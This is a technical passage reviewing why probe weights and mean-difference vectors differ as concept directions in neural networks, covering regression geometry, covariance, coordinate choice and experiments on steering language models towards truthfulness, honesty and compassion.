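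Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found much smaller angles. They wanted to restore honesty or compassion in models that had received malicious system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. For each trait, they had the model respond to 50 prompts under both good and malicious instructions, averaged the activations over each response, and fitted a logistic probe to distinguish the two kinds of response. For compassion, the cosine between the probe's weights and Δμ, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 (37 degrees) in Qwen.

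Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap between the classes. They found honest and dishonest responses harder to separate in Qwen, and argue that the probe's boundary then rotates away from the mean difference to classify more examples correctly. The large angles in the reasoning study fit this explanation, since its classes overlapped considerably. But overlap can't be the only cause, because in the two-channel example with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the Fisher discriminant misclassified only 1% of examples and was still 63 degrees from the mean difference.

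### The weight on each principal component

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, has an exact formula that shows what else sets the angle. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive it using the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates of the data are uncorrelated. Because of this, the squared error contains no products of different components' weights, and each weight can be found separately. For one component, let z_j be the coordinate of example j and y_j its label, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on this component minimises

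Σ_j (w z_j − y_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j y_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component with a tiny variance can therefore get a huge weight. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.1 with the label, and another has variance 0.001 and covariance 0.01. The table shows their weights as the penalty grows, and the angle between the weight vector and the covariance vector (0.1, 0.01).

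| λ/n | Weight on component 1 | Weight on component 2 | Angle to the covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 84° |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 78° |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 42° |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6° |

The weight of 10 may be justified. If the concept is present in half of the examples, the second component has a correlation of 0.63 with the label, compared with 0.20 for the first, so a probe that relies on the second component predicts the label better. At λ/n = 1, the correlation between the probe's score and the label falls from 0.66 to 0.20 because the penalty nearly removes the second component.

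In other cases the large weight comes from sampling noise. In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the label still has some covariance with it, typically about σ_v σ_y/√n, where σ_v and σ_y are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives an unpenalised weight of about σ_y/(σ_v√n), which grows as σ_v shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_y = 1, an unrelated component gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 1 if its standard deviation is 0.01.

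Emneby and colleagues found many such components in Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes for the birth year of named people to 8,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. The variance of the activations was 25,570 along the top principal component but only 0.02 along the weights of the unpenalised probe. It was 3.8 along the weights of the ridge probe that worked best when they intervened on the model, which had λ/n = 1.25. Much of what the unpenalised probe fitted was noise. When they fitted both probes to 80% of the data, its squared error rose from 0.05 on those examples to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

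### From the least-squares weights to the mean difference

When λ/n is much larger than every variance, all the denominators are nearly equal, so the weights become proportional to the covariances with the label. For a label that is 0 or 1, these covariances are π(1 − π)Δμ, so as the penalty grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the mean difference. Emneby and colleagues point out that a component that does not covary with the label gets no weight, however large its variance, so this is different from favouring the components that vary most.

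The formula uses the total covariance Σ_h, but the within-class covariance Σ_W gives the same directions. Write γ for λ/n and c for π(1 − π). The ridge weights satisfy

(Σ_h + γI)w = cΔμ

where I is the identity matrix. Substituting Σ_h = Σ_W + cΔμΔμᵀ and moving the second term to the right gives

(Σ_W + γI)w = c(1 − Δμᵀw)Δμ

The expression in brackets is a single positive number, because Δμᵀw, the gap that the regression predicts between the two classes' average labels, is always smaller than the true gap of 1. The weights therefore point along (Σ_W + γI)⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this family of directions to compare reading with steering, so fitting ridge regression with a series of penalties produces the same family.

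The same penalty can correspond to very different points on the path in different models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of γ = 1 is therefore about a hundred times the average variance in Llama but negligible in Gemma, so they state the penalty as a multiple of the average variance.

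The covariance affects how far the weights can turn along the path. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves that the cosine between the Fisher discriminant and Δμ is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest within-class variance along any direction divided by the smallest. The two vectors are therefore always less than 90 degrees apart, but with variances as unequal as those in Llama-2-7B, the bound allows them to be almost at right angles.

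### Logistic probes and small samples

Most probes of language models use logistic regression, which has no such formula, but its weights satisfy a simple condition. If training minimises the average loss plus (α/2)‖w‖², then at the minimum

αw = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i)h_i

where p_i is the predicted probability for example i. The constant b in the score has no penalty, so the errors y_i − p_i add up to zero, and the total error is the same size in both classes. Up to scale, the weight vector is therefore the difference between two weighted averages, one for each class, in which each example counts in proportion to its error.

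With a strong penalty, the weights are close to zero and every example gets nearly the same probability. All examples in a class then count equally, and w points along Δμ, as in ridge regression. With a weaker penalty, examples that the probe misclassifies or classifies with low confidence count for more, and they can pull w away from Δμ. This supports the explanation by Herbster and colleagues, because overlapping classes contain more such examples.

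With fewer examples than dimensions, an unpenalised probe approaches the largest-margin direction because of how its loss shrinks as the weights grow. When the weights are large, the loss of a correctly classified example is about e^(−m), where m is its score, counted as positive on the correct side. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2. Multiplying the weights by 10 changes their losses to about e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the first example's loss is about 22,000 times the second's. As the weights keep growing, eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the probe's direction.

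A ridge probe tends instead to the part of Δμ orthogonal to the directions in which examples vary within their classes. There are at most n − 2 independent directions of this kind. In that limit, the probe gives every training example of a class the same score. The largest-margin direction matches this one if all the training examples lie on the edge of the gap between the classes, and generally differs otherwise.

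With few examples, even a ridge probe with almost no penalty can point in nearly the same direction as the mean difference, Δμ. For example, 100 activations with 8,192 entries each, the size used in Llama-3.3-70B, vary within their classes along at most 98 directions. If those directions were randomly oriented relative to Δμ, they would contain about 1.2% of its squared length. The rest of Δμ, whose direction the probe approaches as the penalty shrinks, would have a cosine of 0.99 with Δμ. In real activations, a few directions hold most of the variance, and Δμ may overlap with them much more. Still, a probe with so few examples can correct for only a small part of the covariance.

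### How far the fitting explains the disagreement

The two studies of language models differ in all of these respects.

| | Mehrafarin and Konstas | Herbster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Roughly 13,000 for a typical task | 100 for honesty |
| Penalty | Chosen for each probe by AUROC | Fixed at a common software default |
| Scaling | Each entry standardised | Original activations |
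| Activations | Single tokens of reasoning | Averages over whole responses |
| Cosine with the mean difference | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

The number of examples probably matters most. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled 1.77 million activations per layer in Llama and 2.24 million in Qwen. In Llama, a typical task had 250 questions with about 185 activations each. After they balanced the classes and set aside a fifth of the questions, about 13,000 activations remained for training. This is about three times the number of entries in an activation, so their probes could learn much more of the covariance than probes trained on 100 examples, although activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

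The penalties are hard to compare directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α from 0.0001 to 1,000 and chose the one with the best AUROC on questions left out of the fit, so their weights can correct for covariance as much as improves that score. Herbster and colleagues used C = 1, which corresponds to α = 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 examples, well within that range. But they applied it to the original activations, not standardised ones. If the original activations had a variance of 0.01 per entry, as in the smaller Llama model, this penalty would act like a penalty of 1 on standardised activations, and so push the weights harder towards Δμ than a penalty of 0.01 on standardised activations would.

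Standardising the activations also changes the direction that a probe's weights approach under a large penalty. They approach the mean difference of the standardised activations, which is Δμ_j/σ_j for entry j, where σ_j is the entry's standard deviation before standardising. Converting the weights back to the original activations divides them by σ_j again, giving Δμ_j/σ_j². The converted weights therefore don't align with Δμ, however large the penalty, unless the entries where the classes differ all have the same variance. For example, if Δμ = (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the weights approach the direction (1, 0.01), which is 44 degrees from Δμ.

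All three choices would tend to increase the angle in the reasoning study, so together they could explain most of the difference. Neither study varied them one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The angle also depends on the concept, since the same Qwen model with the same penalty setting gave cosines of 0.98 for compassion and 0.80 for honesty. The studies also used different contrasts. One used opposite instructions, which shift a whole response, and averaging over the response's tokens removes much of the noise. The reasoning study compared recovering and failed activations, which come from the same chain of reasoning and have averages that are close together.

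### The stability of the two directions

Weights that depend on small variances should change more from sample to sample than the mean difference does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between these two was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely different questions would probably differ more.

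*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions estimated from two halves of the data, split by topic. For English text and the last token's activation, agreement between the halves was 0.858 in the model E2B and 0.877 in E4B for mean differences, but only 0.516 and 0.676 for probe weights. For Yoruba text in E2B, neither method was reliable, with agreement of 0.105 for mean differences and −0.016 for probe weights. The probes may have been at a disadvantage because they used a fixed penalty and the methods were not compared at layers chosen for probe stability.

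Tuning the penalty makes probe weights more stable. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) refitted each logistic probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples. They did this for six concepts at every layer of three models. The typical cosine between refits, averaged over layers, was 0.81 with a fixed penalty and 0.90 with a penalty tuned for accuracy on separate data. Mean differences were more stable still on average, but the tuned probes matched them at the most stable layers, where cosines were near 1.

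The mean difference was stable, but it classified examples less accurately than the tuned probes of Gao and colleagues. Across six models and the same six concepts, its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower averaged over layers and 4 points lower at the best layers. Probes with the fixed penalty were less reliable than the tuned probes, and on the Common dataset their average accuracy was lower than the mean difference's in five of the six models. Correcting for covariance evidently helps only if the probe can estimate the covariance well enough.

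### Patterns in image networks

In a language model, it is hard to know how activations should change when a concept appears. With images, a researcher can add the concept to a picture and measure the change. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues did this to test concept activation vectors, the usual name for concept directions in image networks. These vectors commonly come from the weights of a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, but Pahde and colleagues propose using the activation pattern, which here is the mean difference.

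They begin with simulated activations that have two entries. The concept adds (1, 0), and both entries have independent noise with variance σ². A further source of noise lies along the direction (sin τ, −cos τ), where the angle τ can be varied. The mean difference is (1, 0) for every τ, but Fisher's formula gives weights proportional to

(σ² + cos²τ, sin τ cos τ)

If σ² = 0.1 and τ is 45 degrees, the weights point along (0.6, 0.5), 40 degrees from the concept's direction. The weights keep the concept's direction only when the added noise is parallel or perpendicular to it.

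Pahde and colleagues tested trained networks on three datasets with concepts they could control. They printed timestamps on some melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. They compared each concept direction with the change in activations between two versions of the same image, with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three datasets, the patterns were closer to this change than the support vector machine's weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the features brought the weights closer to the measured change, but the patterns were still closer.

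The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because the mean difference estimates the average change in activations when a concept is added to randomly chosen images. Two further tests measured the effect on applications. The first, a common test of whether a network uses a concept, measures how often a small step along the concept direction raises the output for a class. A result of one half means that the concept has no consistent influence. The bird networks had to use the part that defined each class, so the result should have been far from one half. With patterns, it was as far from one half as possible in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier weights understated the influence. In ResNet18, every method gave a result as far from one half as possible.

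In the other test, they retrained networks that had learned to rely on the timestamps or the brightness, adding a penalty on sensitivity along the concept direction. The table shows the share of images the networks then classified correctly when every test image contained the misleading feature. "Best weights" is the highest result among four types of linear classifier.

| Network | Dataset | No correction | Best weights | Pattern |
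|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Hand X-rays | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Skin photographs | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | Hand X-rays | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | Skin photographs | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hand X-rays | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin photographs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Patterns did better in five of the six cases, but they sometimes reduced accuracy on ordinary images. ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin photographs fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern, but stayed at or above 0.82 with all of the classifier weights. Patterns also had a smaller advantage for band-aids, which occur naturally next to some lesions in the skin photographs. Removing the networks' reliance on band-aids led to similar accuracy with patterns and weights, partly because two of the three networks had hardly relied on them.

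## Why might adding a probe's weights steer a model poorly?

Haufe and colleagues' theorem shows how to convert a probe's weights into a pattern, the direction along which activations vary with the probe's score. The theorem describes only activations that arise naturally, and its proof assumes nothing about what a network does after someone alters an activation. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the pattern is a better steering vector than the weights.

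Three networks could compute the same activations up to some layer but use them differently afterward. In the two-channel example, the first network uses only channel 1, the second uses the optimal decoder, and the third ignores both channels. The probe's weights, the covariance and the pattern are the same for all three. But adding the pattern affects only the first two networks, and adding the weights changes the second network's readout five times as much as the first's.

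Predicting how a direction will steer the model therefore requires an assumption about the network. Arguments for the mean difference, Δμ, assume one of three things: that later layers read the concept roughly along Δμ, that they respond badly to unnatural activations, or that nobody knows which direction they read.

### What the later layers read

Suppose a later layer responds to the activation through a linear readout gᵀh, whose weights g the network learned in its own training. Adding a vector v changes this readout by

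gᵀ(h + v) − gᵀh = gᵀv

Real layers are not linear, but the formula holds approximately for a small v if g is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each entry of h.

In the two-channel example, the mean difference is Δμ = (3, 0) and the probe's weights are w = (1, 2). A step of length one is (1, 0) along Δμ and (0.45, 0.89) along w. If the network reads only channel 1, so that g = (1, 0), the step along Δμ changes the readout by 1. The step along w changes it by only 0.45, because most of that step is in channel 2. If the network instead uses the optimal decoder, g = (1, 2), the changes are 1 and 2.24, so the step along w has the larger effect. For steps of equal length, the one at the smaller angle to g always changes the readout more. This argument is therefore a reason to prefer the mean difference only if g is closer in angle to Δμ than to w.

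That premise may be wrong. Noise in a readout can hurt a network's predictions just as it hurts a probe's, so training may push g towards the optimal decoder. But a fitted probe isn't the optimal decoder for the network's task. Some of its weights come from sampling noise in a few thousand labelled examples, which played no part in the network's training. Others cancel noise typical of the probe's dataset, such as film reviews, and may be useless on other text. These parts of w probably have no counterpart in g.

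Sadeghi and Becker derive a numerical prediction from this argument by assuming that only the component of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. A direction's effect is then proportional to its cosine with Δμ times the strength of the push. At the probe end of their path between the two directions, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and pushes could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along Δμ for the same disturbance to unrelated text. The best probes should therefore have roughly a third to two thirds of the steering effect of Δμ. The prediction was fairly accurate about where the best steering directions lay, but the assumption failed for sentiment in two of three models, where the part of the push at right angles to Δμ also steered the model.

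Later layers also read other things from the same activation, and adding w can change those too. In the heartbeat example, the signal appears in the channels as (1, 0), the distractor appears as (1, 1), and the perfect decoder is (1, −1). These weights can be written as

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

Adding the decoder's weights to a recording therefore raises the signal by two units and lowers the distractor by one, even though the decoder's output does not depend on the distractor. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises only the signal.

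Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same situation in language models. They suppose that a model represents truth along a direction θ_t and some other feature along θ_f, that the two are not at right angles, and that the other feature varies independently of truth in the dataset. If both vectors have length one and the angle between them is φ, a readout that responds to truth and ignores the other feature must be at right angles to θ_f. Up to scale, it is

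w = θ_t − cos φ · θ_f

Adding this w raises truth by one unit and lowers the other feature by cos φ, which is half a unit at 60 degrees. Marks and Tegmark therefore use Δμ as their candidate truth direction. They correct it with the inverse covariance only when classifying new examples from the same dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* also builds its directions from class means, because probe weights may serve only to cancel noise.

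This side effect matters even if the network reads the concept with the optimal decoder. The network would then respond more strongly to a step along w than to an equally long step along Δμ, but it would also behave as if the other feature had changed. Whether that is harmful depends on what the feature is and whether later layers use it.

### Staying near natural activations

Steering can also fail because the altered activation is unlike any that the model normally produces. Later layers learned to process natural activations, and training did not constrain how they respond to others. If this is the main problem, a good steering vector should achieve the desired change while moving the activation as little as possible relative to how much activations naturally vary.

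A common measure of such a move δ is

√(δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ)

If δ lies along a principal component of the activations within a class, this measure is the length of δ divided by the standard deviation in that direction. A move therefore counts as large if it is in a direction in which natural activations hardly vary.

Suppose we want to raise the probe's score by c, so that wᵀδ = c, with the smallest possible move in these standard units. At the minimum, the gradient of the squared cost, 2Σ_W⁻¹δ, must be parallel to w, the gradient of the constraint. Hence Σ_W⁻¹δ = kw for some number k, and so δ = kΣ_W w. The constraint fixes k:

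δ = c Σ_W w / (wᵀΣ_W w), with a cost of |c| / √(wᵀΣ_W w)

The smallest move is along Σ_W w, the activation pattern, and for the Fisher discriminant this is the direction of Δμ. Minimising ordinary length instead replaces Σ_W with the identity matrix in the same derivation, which gives

δ = c w / ‖w‖²

Adding the weights raises the probe's output by a given amount with the smallest change to the activations, if changes in all directions count equally. If changes count more in directions along which activations vary less, the smallest change comes from adding the pattern instead.

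In the two-channel example, the smallest move that raises the score h₁ + 2h₂ by one unit is (1, 0) if size is measured in standard units and (0.2, 0.4) if it is measured by ordinary length. The second move is less than half as long as the first, but it is larger in standard units (1.86 versus 1.54).

Where the moves end up matters, even if a difference of 20% seems small. Adding Δμ to an average negative example, (−1.5, 0), gives the average positive one, (1.5, 0). Adding 0.6w, which raises the score by the same amount, gives (−0.9, 1.2). This point gets the same probe score as the average positive example, but it is 3.1 standard units from the centre of the positive class, farther than 99% of natural positive examples, and 5.6 units from the centre of the negative class.

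When a probe puts substantial weight on low-variance directions, raising its score by adding the weights can take a much larger shift, relative to the activations' variance, than adding the pattern. Suppose there are two uncorrelated components, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance v, and a probe with weights (1, 1). The pattern is then (1, v). The table shows the size of the shift, relative to the variance, needed to raise the score by one unit.

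| Variance of component 2 | Cost along the pattern | Cost along the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 15.82 |

A step along the weights raises both components equally, however little the second one varies in natural activations. A step along the pattern changes the score almost entirely through the first component. Low variance alone doesn't create this gap. If all the weight were on component 2, the weights and the pattern would point in the same direction, and no other step could raise the score by the same amount with a less unusual change in activations. The gap is large when the probe relies on low-variance directions but a step along a higher-variance direction could have changed its score as much while staying closer to natural variation.

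Trained networks have directions along which the activations vary very little. Emneby and colleagues fitted an unpenalised birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B, and the activations had a variance of only 0.02 along its weights. A step of length one along those weights is therefore at least seven standard deviations.

This argument assumes that the probe's score is the thing to change. If the network uses a different readout, a different move is best. For the readout (1, 0), for example, the move that departs least from natural activations is along (1.02, −0.30), since a rise in channel 1 naturally goes with a fall in channel 2. The argument also assumes that the covariance describes natural activations well, which is true of a Gaussian cloud but not of a curved surface. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose output is a bell-shaped distribution over numbers. To move its mean from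 300 towards 700, the experimenters added the difference between the probe weights for the two values. This pushed the activations far from the surface on which natural ones lie, and the outputs moved away from the bell shape. A long straight step along the pattern could also leave a curved surface.

The first two arguments also depend on how we match the sizes of the steps we compare. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it moves its own probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the value for the average true one. Other comparisons give all vectors the same length. For the two-channel example, the table shows the effect of a step along w as a multiple of the effect of a step along Δμ, under three ways of matching.

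| What the two steps have in common | Network reads (1, 0) | Network reads (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| Change in the probe's score | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Length in standard units | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The probe's weights outperform the activation pattern only if the network uses the optimal decoder and the two steps have equal Euclidean length. Anyone comparing the two directions therefore has to justify how they match the step sizes.

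### How the choice of coordinates enters

Ordinary length and standard units are two of many ways to measure the size of a move δ. If the size is √(δᵀMδ), for some matrix M that gives every nonzero move a positive size, the derivation above shows that the smallest move that raises the probe's score by a given amount is along M⁻¹w. This direction is the weights when M is the identity matrix and the pattern when M is Σ_W⁻¹.

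Park and colleagues propose to measure a change in the activation by how much it changes the model's output. They work at the final layer, where each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the dot products of these vectors with the activation determine the token probabilities. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small change δ, it is about ½δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities. If w is the probe's weight vector, the small step that raises the probe's score by a given amount with the least divergence is therefore along C⁻¹w, which generally differs from both the weights and the pattern. This direction shifts as the activation moves, because C depends on the activation, so the best path for a larger change is curved.

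Park and colleagues give the example of steering from male to female after the text "He is my", which should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. They prove that their path disturbs the rest of the distribution least if the concept's probability separates cleanly from everything else and the probe gives the concept's true probability everywhere. They call the second condition stringent. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", C contains no variation from male to female, so no step solves the equation exactly. They therefore add a constant to the diagonal of C, as a ridge penalty does for a probe. In their experiments, the method disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe vector did, but it covers only the final layer, and researchers often steer earlier ones.

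The choice of M also explains why adding weights to activations depends on the coordinates. When every activation h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av and a weight vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Suppose a researcher adds the weights in the new coordinates and then converts the result back to the old ones. The displacement is

A⁻¹A⁻ᵀw = (AᵀA)⁻¹w

Adding the probe's weights in the coordinates Ax makes the smallest change to the activation x that raises the probe's output by a given amount, when size is measured using M = AᵀA. This choice of coordinates therefore assumes that ordinary length in them is the right measure of size.

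For example, suppose the researcher records channel 2 in different units, so that its values are t times as large. The weights (1, 2) become (1, 2/t), and adding them is the same as adding (1, 2/t²) in the original units. With t = 10, the added vector is (1, 0.02), about one degree from the mean difference. With t = 0.1, it is (1, 200), almost at right angles to the mean difference. The network and the probe's scores are the same in both cases. The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because converting it back always gives the original displacement.

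Yao and colleagues use group theory to prove that any rule for turning a probe's weights into a nonzero displacement depends on the choice of coordinates. A two-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a rule turns the weights (1, 0) into the displacement (p, q). If we keep h₁ but replace h₂ with ah₁ + bh₂, where b is not zero, the score is still h₁. The weights are therefore still (1, 0), and the rule must again give (p, q). But in the new coordinates the original displacement is (p, ap + bq). The two agree for every a and every nonzero b only if p and q are both zero.

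Converting a probe's weights into a steering direction requires additional information, which the covariance of the activations provides. Whitening and the causal inner product are other ways to fix a measure of length and angle. If the only allowed changes of coordinates are rotations and reflections, ordinary length is enough, and weights and displacements transform in the same way. Yao and colleagues point out that ridge-type penalties impose this restriction even on the probe itself. Under other changes of coordinates, the penalty selects a different decoder, not just a different description of the same one.

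Lengths and angles may still be meaningful in a trained network's own coordinates, but Yao and colleagues say that anyone making a more general claim should show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

The two transformation rules matter in practice when researchers move directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and another in the reverse direction. They moved steering vectors from A to B with the first map, and probes with the transpose of the second. Each kind of vector transferred well only under its own rule. If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same vector.

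### When the model's own concept is unknown

Both the readout argument and the minimal-move argument require some knowledge of the network. In *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal* (2023), a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose asked what one can guarantee without that knowledge. She wanted to explain Marks and Tegmark's finding that mean differences changed a model's judgements of truth more effectively than other directions.

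She starts from the premise that a researcher's labels may not match the concept the model uses. For example, labels for truth may contain human misconceptions, or the model may rely on something correlated with truth. She assumes only that the model's concept is a linear readout βᵀh + b, and that it predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would.

"Better" refers to a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The loss must be convex in the score, meaning that the loss at an average score is never more than the average loss. It must also fall, or at least not rise, as the score increases for examples with the concept, and do the opposite for examples without it. The loss used in logistic regression satisfies both conditions. The first part of the theorem is that every linear readout with a lower expected loss than the best constant satisfies

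βᵀΔμ > 0

To prove it, suppose that βᵀΔμ ≤ 0. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of examples with and without the concept, and m the overall average. Since m₁ − m₀ = βᵀΔμ, it follows that m₁ ≤ m ≤ m₀. Now replace the readout's scores in two steps:

1. Give every example the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.
2. Change both class averages to m. Scores of examples with the concept rise or stay the same, and scores of examples without it fall or stay the same, so the expected loss again can't increase.

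The result is a constant prediction whose loss is no higher than the readout's. So the readout doesn't beat the best constant, which contradicts the assumption.

The converse is also true, up to scale. If βᵀΔμ > 0, then some positive multiple of β, with a suitable offset, beats every constant. For logistic regression this takes one line. Start from the best constant, which predicts the probability π for every example, and add cβᵀh to the score. At c = 0, the expected loss changes with c at the rate

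−π(1 − π)βᵀΔμ

This is negative, so a small enough c lowers the loss.

Together, the two parts imply that Δμ is the only direction that raises every readout that beats a constant. A step along Δμ raises them all because βᵀΔμ is positive for each. For any other direction u, some vector β has a positive product with Δμ and a negative one with u. By the converse, a scaled version of this β beats a constant, but a step along u lowers its score. In the two-channel example, the readout (1, −1) classifies 87% of examples correctly. Adding the probe's weights (1, 2) changes its score by 1 − 2 = −1, which would steer a network that used this readout in the wrong direction.

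Belrose's proof of this last part needs a small repair. It lets the part of β at right angles to Δμ grow without limit, which makes the worst case arbitrarily bad. But large weights on noisy entries can make a readout worse than a constant, and such readouts are excluded. Scaling the whole readout down makes it admissible again without altering the sign of the change, so the conclusion about direction still holds.

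The guarantee covers the sign of the change but sets no minimum size. The readout (ε, 1) has a positive product with Δμ for every positive ε, so a scaled version of it beats a constant. But a step of length one along Δμ changes the output of (ε, 1) by only ε, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The worst case along Δμ is therefore zero, the same as for not steering. Δμ is still the best choice by this criterion because every other direction has a negative worst case.

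The weights can also steer a particular readout far better than Δμ. With ε = 0.1, the readout still classifies 68% of examples correctly. A step of length one along Δμ changes the readout by 0.1, while the same step along w changes it by 0.94.

A stronger assumption gives a minimum size. Suppose the model's readout separates the classes by at least s, measured as the gap between its average scores divided by their standard deviation within a class. The cosine between β and Δμ is then at least

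s √v_min / ‖Δμ‖

where v_min is the smallest within-class variance along any direction. For s = 2, or 84% correct, this is 0.16 in the two-channel example. In a language model, where some directions have almost no variance, it could be close to zero.

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, repeat the theorem to justify steering with mean differences, and call the effect "strictly positive". This is correct for each readout separately, but it doesn't imply that steering will have a noticeable effect. Even at the best layer, their vectors for abstract concepts such as justice brought out the concept in only 16% to 36% of tests, depending on the model.

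The case for Δμ is stronger when the change in a readout is compared with the gap between its average scores for the two classes. Adding the whole mean difference, rather than a step of length one, changes any linear readout by exactly this gap, βᵀΔμ = m₁ − m₀. An average negative example then gets the score of an average positive one, whichever readout the network uses. Δμ is the only vector that does this for every readout, because the difference between two such vectors would have a zero dot product with every β in a half-space and so would have to be zero.

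This property is also a weakness, because it applies to every readout that predicts the labels, including readouts of other concepts. If true statements in the dataset tend to be shorter, adding Δμ changes a linear readout of length by the average difference in length between the classes. This counts as a success under the theorem, because the readout the researcher wants is unknown and could have been the one for length.

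## Do mean-difference vectors steer better than probe weights in experiments?

In most direct comparisons, adding the mean-difference vector has steered language models better than adding a probe's weights. The size of the advantage depends partly on how experimenters choose the distance to move along each direction, and in some cases that choice could change which vector steers better.

### Two early tests on truth

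Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer questions more truthfully by steering the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each head, they fitted a logistic probe to tell true from false answers in TruthfulQA, and they chose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote an answer, they added ασv to each chosen head's output, where v is the steering direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, and α is the steering strength.

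They tried four kinds of direction: the probe's weights, the mean difference, a random direction, and one from contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS searches for a direction that consistently separates pairs of opposite answers to the same question, without labels for which answer is true. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always declining to comment. The last column of the table shows the side effect of steering, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on web text with and without it.

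| Direction | Chosen α | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe's weights. The choice of heads can't explain this gap, since the heads were chosen by the accuracy of their probes. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the mean-difference score had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs.

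The mean difference also had 4.5 times the side effect. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step. If the gain grows in proportion to the step, a smaller step along the mean difference, with the same side effect as the probe's weights (0.06), would gain about 11.8/√4.5 = 5.6 points, only slightly more than the 4.3 points from the weights. But a larger step along the weights might not have gained much more. Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each direction and report that the mean difference tolerated stronger steering.

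Marks and Tegmark compared the same kinds of direction in LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". To find which activations influence the model's verdict on a statement, they first ran the model on a prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied single activations from this run into the run with the false statement. Copying activations at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it changed the verdict. These activations seemed to represent the whole statement, so they looked for truth directions there.

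They measured the effect of steering with the normalised indirect effect, or NIE. The model reads several statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one without a label. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next word. PD⁻ is its average for false statements, PD⁺ its average for true ones, and PD* its average for false statements with steering. Then

NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

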